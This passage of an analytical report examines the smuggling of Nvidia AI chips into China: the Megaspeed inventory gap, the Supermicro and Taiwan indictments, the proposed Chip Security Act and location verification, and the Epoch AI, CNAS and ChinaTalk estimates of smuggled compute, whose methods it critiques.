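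Megaspeed rents computing power to the Chinese company Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia. A spokesperson said its services were permitted cloud activity, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Renting was legal, but it does not explain the gap between Megaspeed's Nvidia imports and its usage data.

Nvidia's replies appear in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses and the missing hardware was there, but gave no number. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

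Bloomberg has since found another discrepancy. When Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's staff used the same count for their site checks, they could honestly have reported that every chip was in place, because the uncounted chips were not on their list. Treaty inspectors who compared a declaration with what they found in the buildings could make the same mistake, unless they also had customs data or the server makers' sales records.

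Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, that November. A partner or distributor that had bought the chips earlier may have supplied them.

US officials have had more evidence than the public. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and sent agents to Megaspeed's premises in Singapore the next month, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. As of November 11, 2026, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). It is still unclear how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, went to China. Megaspeed's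 owners are also hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a web of owners with possible ties to China.

### Records that could narrow the gap

Among these records, only sellers' serial numbers already cover old chips. The US government can demand sales records in an investigation, as it did from Nvidia, but tracing becomes less reliable after the first sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* points out that individual chips become much harder to trace once they have been built into servers and shipped. A treaty authority would also need the server makers' records to link each chip to a server and each server to a customer.

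The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has proposed a rule requiring that the government be notified of chip transfers. The rule would cover an old chip the next time it changed hands, but it would miss chips that stayed with their first buyer. Smugglers would also have a strong incentive not to report.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would place a narrower duty on exporters. They would have to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security if they obtained credible information that a chip was in an unauthorized place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The bill's main requirement is a way to verify where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026.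 On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

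In the committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department has up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after that. A chip already in Malaysia that stayed with its owner would apparently be exempt, as would one that never left the United States. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it could more than double before the requirement takes effect.

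The technology could cover older chips than the bill does. One method times a signal between a chip and a server in a known place, and developers have demonstrated it on H100s without changing the hardware, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, and no part of mainland China is that close. A slow response is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because networks also cause delays. A chip that never responds may be smuggled, broken or offline.

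The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would also allow periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the Commerce Department might not require signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so owners with warning could move chips before the auditors arrived.

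## Smuggled chips: cases, market reports and the models built on them

In most known smuggling cases, a company outside China, often a trading firm or cloud provider in Southeast Asia, bought the chips and passed them on to Chinese buyers. The public estimates of the size of this trade all extrapolate from what prosecutors disclose and what dealers tell journalists.

### What the cases add up to

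Epoch AI added up the chips in public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and got a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. One US indictment, which concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro, covers half of that computing power (141,000 H100e). The unexplained gap in Megaspeed's inventory accounts for another 111,000 H100e, and the other ten cases together account for about 30,000.

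The Supermicro charges became public in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Scaled by dollar value, that is about 29,000 H100e. The tally counts the whole $2.5 billion, although the indictment alleges only that "most" of the servers went to China.

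One of the three defendants, a contractor named Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and that Steven Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, is still at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish how many servers reached China.

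The case also illustrates why treaty inspectors would have to test machines as well as count them. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage sites, but prosecutors allege that the servers Supermicro had sold were already in China.

The smaller cases vary in strength. A plea deal in a case against the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, less than 1% of the tally. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a case that adds 400 A100s. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand. That case adds nothing to the tally, which excludes attempts known to have failed.

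Two large cases have become public since Epoch AI published its tally in April 2026. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), in the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight chips per server and about 2.5 H100e per chip, those would total about 1,500 H100e. In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, that would be about 17,000 H100e. Even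 if all these servers reached China, the two cases would raise the tally by about 7%.

### Dealers, listings and the CNAS estimates

The first serious estimate, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, appeared in October 2023, before any large smuggling case. Their best guess was that smugglers would bring hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, into China that year. They forecast that a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year, though their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

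Allen said in *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024.

Grunewald and Fist's later CNAS paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every seller had that much, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips.

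The listings are weak evidence of how many chips entered China. Only some sellers on one of the three sites gave any stock figure, some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have been advertising the same chips. But large buyers probably deal directly with suppliers and never look at such listings. The figure also covers only chips on offer in December 2024, while the goal was to estimate how many had entered China over the whole year.

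For that they built a Monte Carlo simulation. Its main scenario multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. *The Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 sellers in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, and that each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. When a range is this wide, a sensible midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

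- dealers: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- chips per dealer per month: √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130.4
- chips per year: 75.5 × 130.4 × 12 ≈ 118,000

A second scenario assumes that one to ten cloud companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99% of them to China. The midpoints give about 63,000 more chips. Grunewald and Fist put a 75% chance on the first scenario alone, 20% on both together and 5% on their whole approach being wrong. The resulting median for 2024 is about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI gives the model's 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000.

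Most of that width comes from the range assumed for sales per dealer. The bottom is about 200 chips a year, the average suggested by news reports. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year. The top is far higher because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips.

Other reporting suggests that the bottom of the interval is too low. According to Allen, journalists at *The Information*, a technology news site, interviewed people from eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. One Chinese buyer paid $120 million for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks would have handled at least 16,000 chips in total by the middle of the year, and there were many other sellers.

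Grunewald and Fist are inconsistent about how sure they are. They write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips entered China in 2024. In another they call more than 100,000 "more likely than not", and their summary gives a range that starts at 10,000. The stronger wording does not fit their model, in which a total below 100,000 is quite possible. They also expect that they underestimated the difficulties of smuggling, because they focused on how it could succeed.

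Later cases suggest that bulk buying is a more important smuggling route than the CNAS model assumed. The model gave it only a 20% chance of being a major route in 2024, but two bulk buyers account for almost 90% of Epoch AI's tally.

### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI's April 2026 model estimates a single quantity in two ways. One starts from chips that left their declared buyers (diversion), and the other from sales inside China (resale).

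The diversion estimate discounts the doubtful allegations and then scales up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that about 80% of what prosecutors and journalists report is accurate. The sum below is a rough reconstruction from these assumptions, with midpoints in place of Epoch AI's random draws:

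| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, three quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, half of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| The other ten cases | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 191,000 |
| Less 20% for false or overstated reports | about 150,000 |

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to light. Epoch AI's median is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. Dividing 150,000 by 80% gives about 190,000 H100e, by 25% gives 600,000, and by 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI's published diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the reconstruction comes close. (A footnote in Epoch AI's report puts the top of the detection range at 60%, which would lift the low figure to 250,000. The published interval fits 80% better.)

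The estimate therefore varies by a factor of eight depending on the detection rate, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Epoch AI drew on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The Supermicro indictment, for example, covers two years of purchases.

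There are also reasons to expect a low detection rate. Grunewald and Fist report that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and a US-Chinese agreement reportedly restrict American investigations inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Searches of public records have also found very few chips. C4ADS searched six months of Chinese government records and found purchases of 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, or about 440 chips at the same average price per chip. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

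How far the true total exceeds the tally of known cases depends largely on how concentrated the trade is. If a few bulk buyers supply most of the chips, prosecutors and journalists may already have found the largest ones, and the total could be close to the tally. If hundreds of small operators supply most of them, the known cases are a small fraction of the total. The large number of dealers in China is consistent with either possibility, because they could all be reselling chips from the same few suppliers.

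Random inspections would let officials calculate roughly what share of exported chips is missing, instead of guessing from court cases, which cannot show it. In 2023, CNAS proposed that US officials pick exported chips at random from a registry and ask the owners to show them. By the same arithmetic as in Shavit's proposal, checking 229 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 10,000 out of a million were missing.

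### The resale side and the combined result

Epoch AI took most of the inputs for its resale estimate from CNAS. It kept the CNAS range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. It also kept the CNAS range for sales per dealer, except for the months in 2025 when the US blocked sales of the H20. For those months it allowed for much larger dealers, because the *Financial Times* had reported that one sold almost $400 million of chips. It assumed that journalists could find the dealers who handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and scaled up the estimate to include the rest. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

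Epoch AI then combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, most of the AI computing power in China would be smuggled.

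The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion has more weight, because of the averaging. Both estimates have a long tail of very high values, so one high draw raises an average more than one low draw lowers it.

Averaging also makes the combined interval narrower than either original interval. This is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, and they may not be, because five cases appear on both the diversion list and the resale list. The *Financial Times* also reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China between April and July 2025, and an unknown share of them may have been in the servers described in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

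### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts the total smuggled at about 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, but it covers all of 2025 and takes account of the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, so it must have appeared between that indictment and Epoch AI's own report at the end of April 2026.

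Zakaria took the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each as one H100e, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a new simulation. The table shows the medians, including Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | from CNAS | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | no estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
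| 2025, H100e | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | no estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The CNAS figure falls to 103,000 when converted to H100e, because about a third of the chips in that model are older A100s. Converted the same way, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells.

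ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e. The lower limit is the sum of the low ends for the two years, and the upper limit is the sum of the high ends. This makes the range wider than a true 90% interval, unless the errors in both years always go the same way.

The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI medians each fall within the other's range, but this is not strong confirmation because the estimates share many inputs. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024 directly, and Epoch AI used the CNAS inputs for half of its model. Both relied on the same *Financial Times* investigation and the same indictment. If the average dealer sells 30 chips a month instead of 130, both estimates are too high. Only the diversion side of Epoch AI's model does not rely on the dealer counts, and it depends on the guessed detection rate.

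The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. Before the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. After the indictment, Zakaria increased the minimum that smugglers must have moved, which raised the median by 30%. A new case does not necessarily raise the estimate in a model that includes a detection rate. If the case concerns chips shipped before 2026, it may only show that prosecutors have found a larger share of a total that already allowed for undetected chips.

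A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its total for China, about 2.8 million H100e, is nearly the same as Zakaria's. But that total includes around 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) that Chinese companies rent abroad. Halving or doubling the smuggling estimate would make little difference to how closely the two totals match.

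### Nvidia's response

Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips into China. Lawfare summed up the company's earlier answer to whether it was happening as "no". On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

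Huang (2026) said in his written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This is compatible with any of the estimates, because his statement does not cover customers Nvidia did not suspect or chips passed on after the first sale. Huang also said that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

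Huang spoke of smuggling in the present tense, while the estimates by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling would rise or fall in 2026. The US had relaxed its export rules on paper, and investigators had disrupted several large operations, but it was unclear how many chips China could buy legally.
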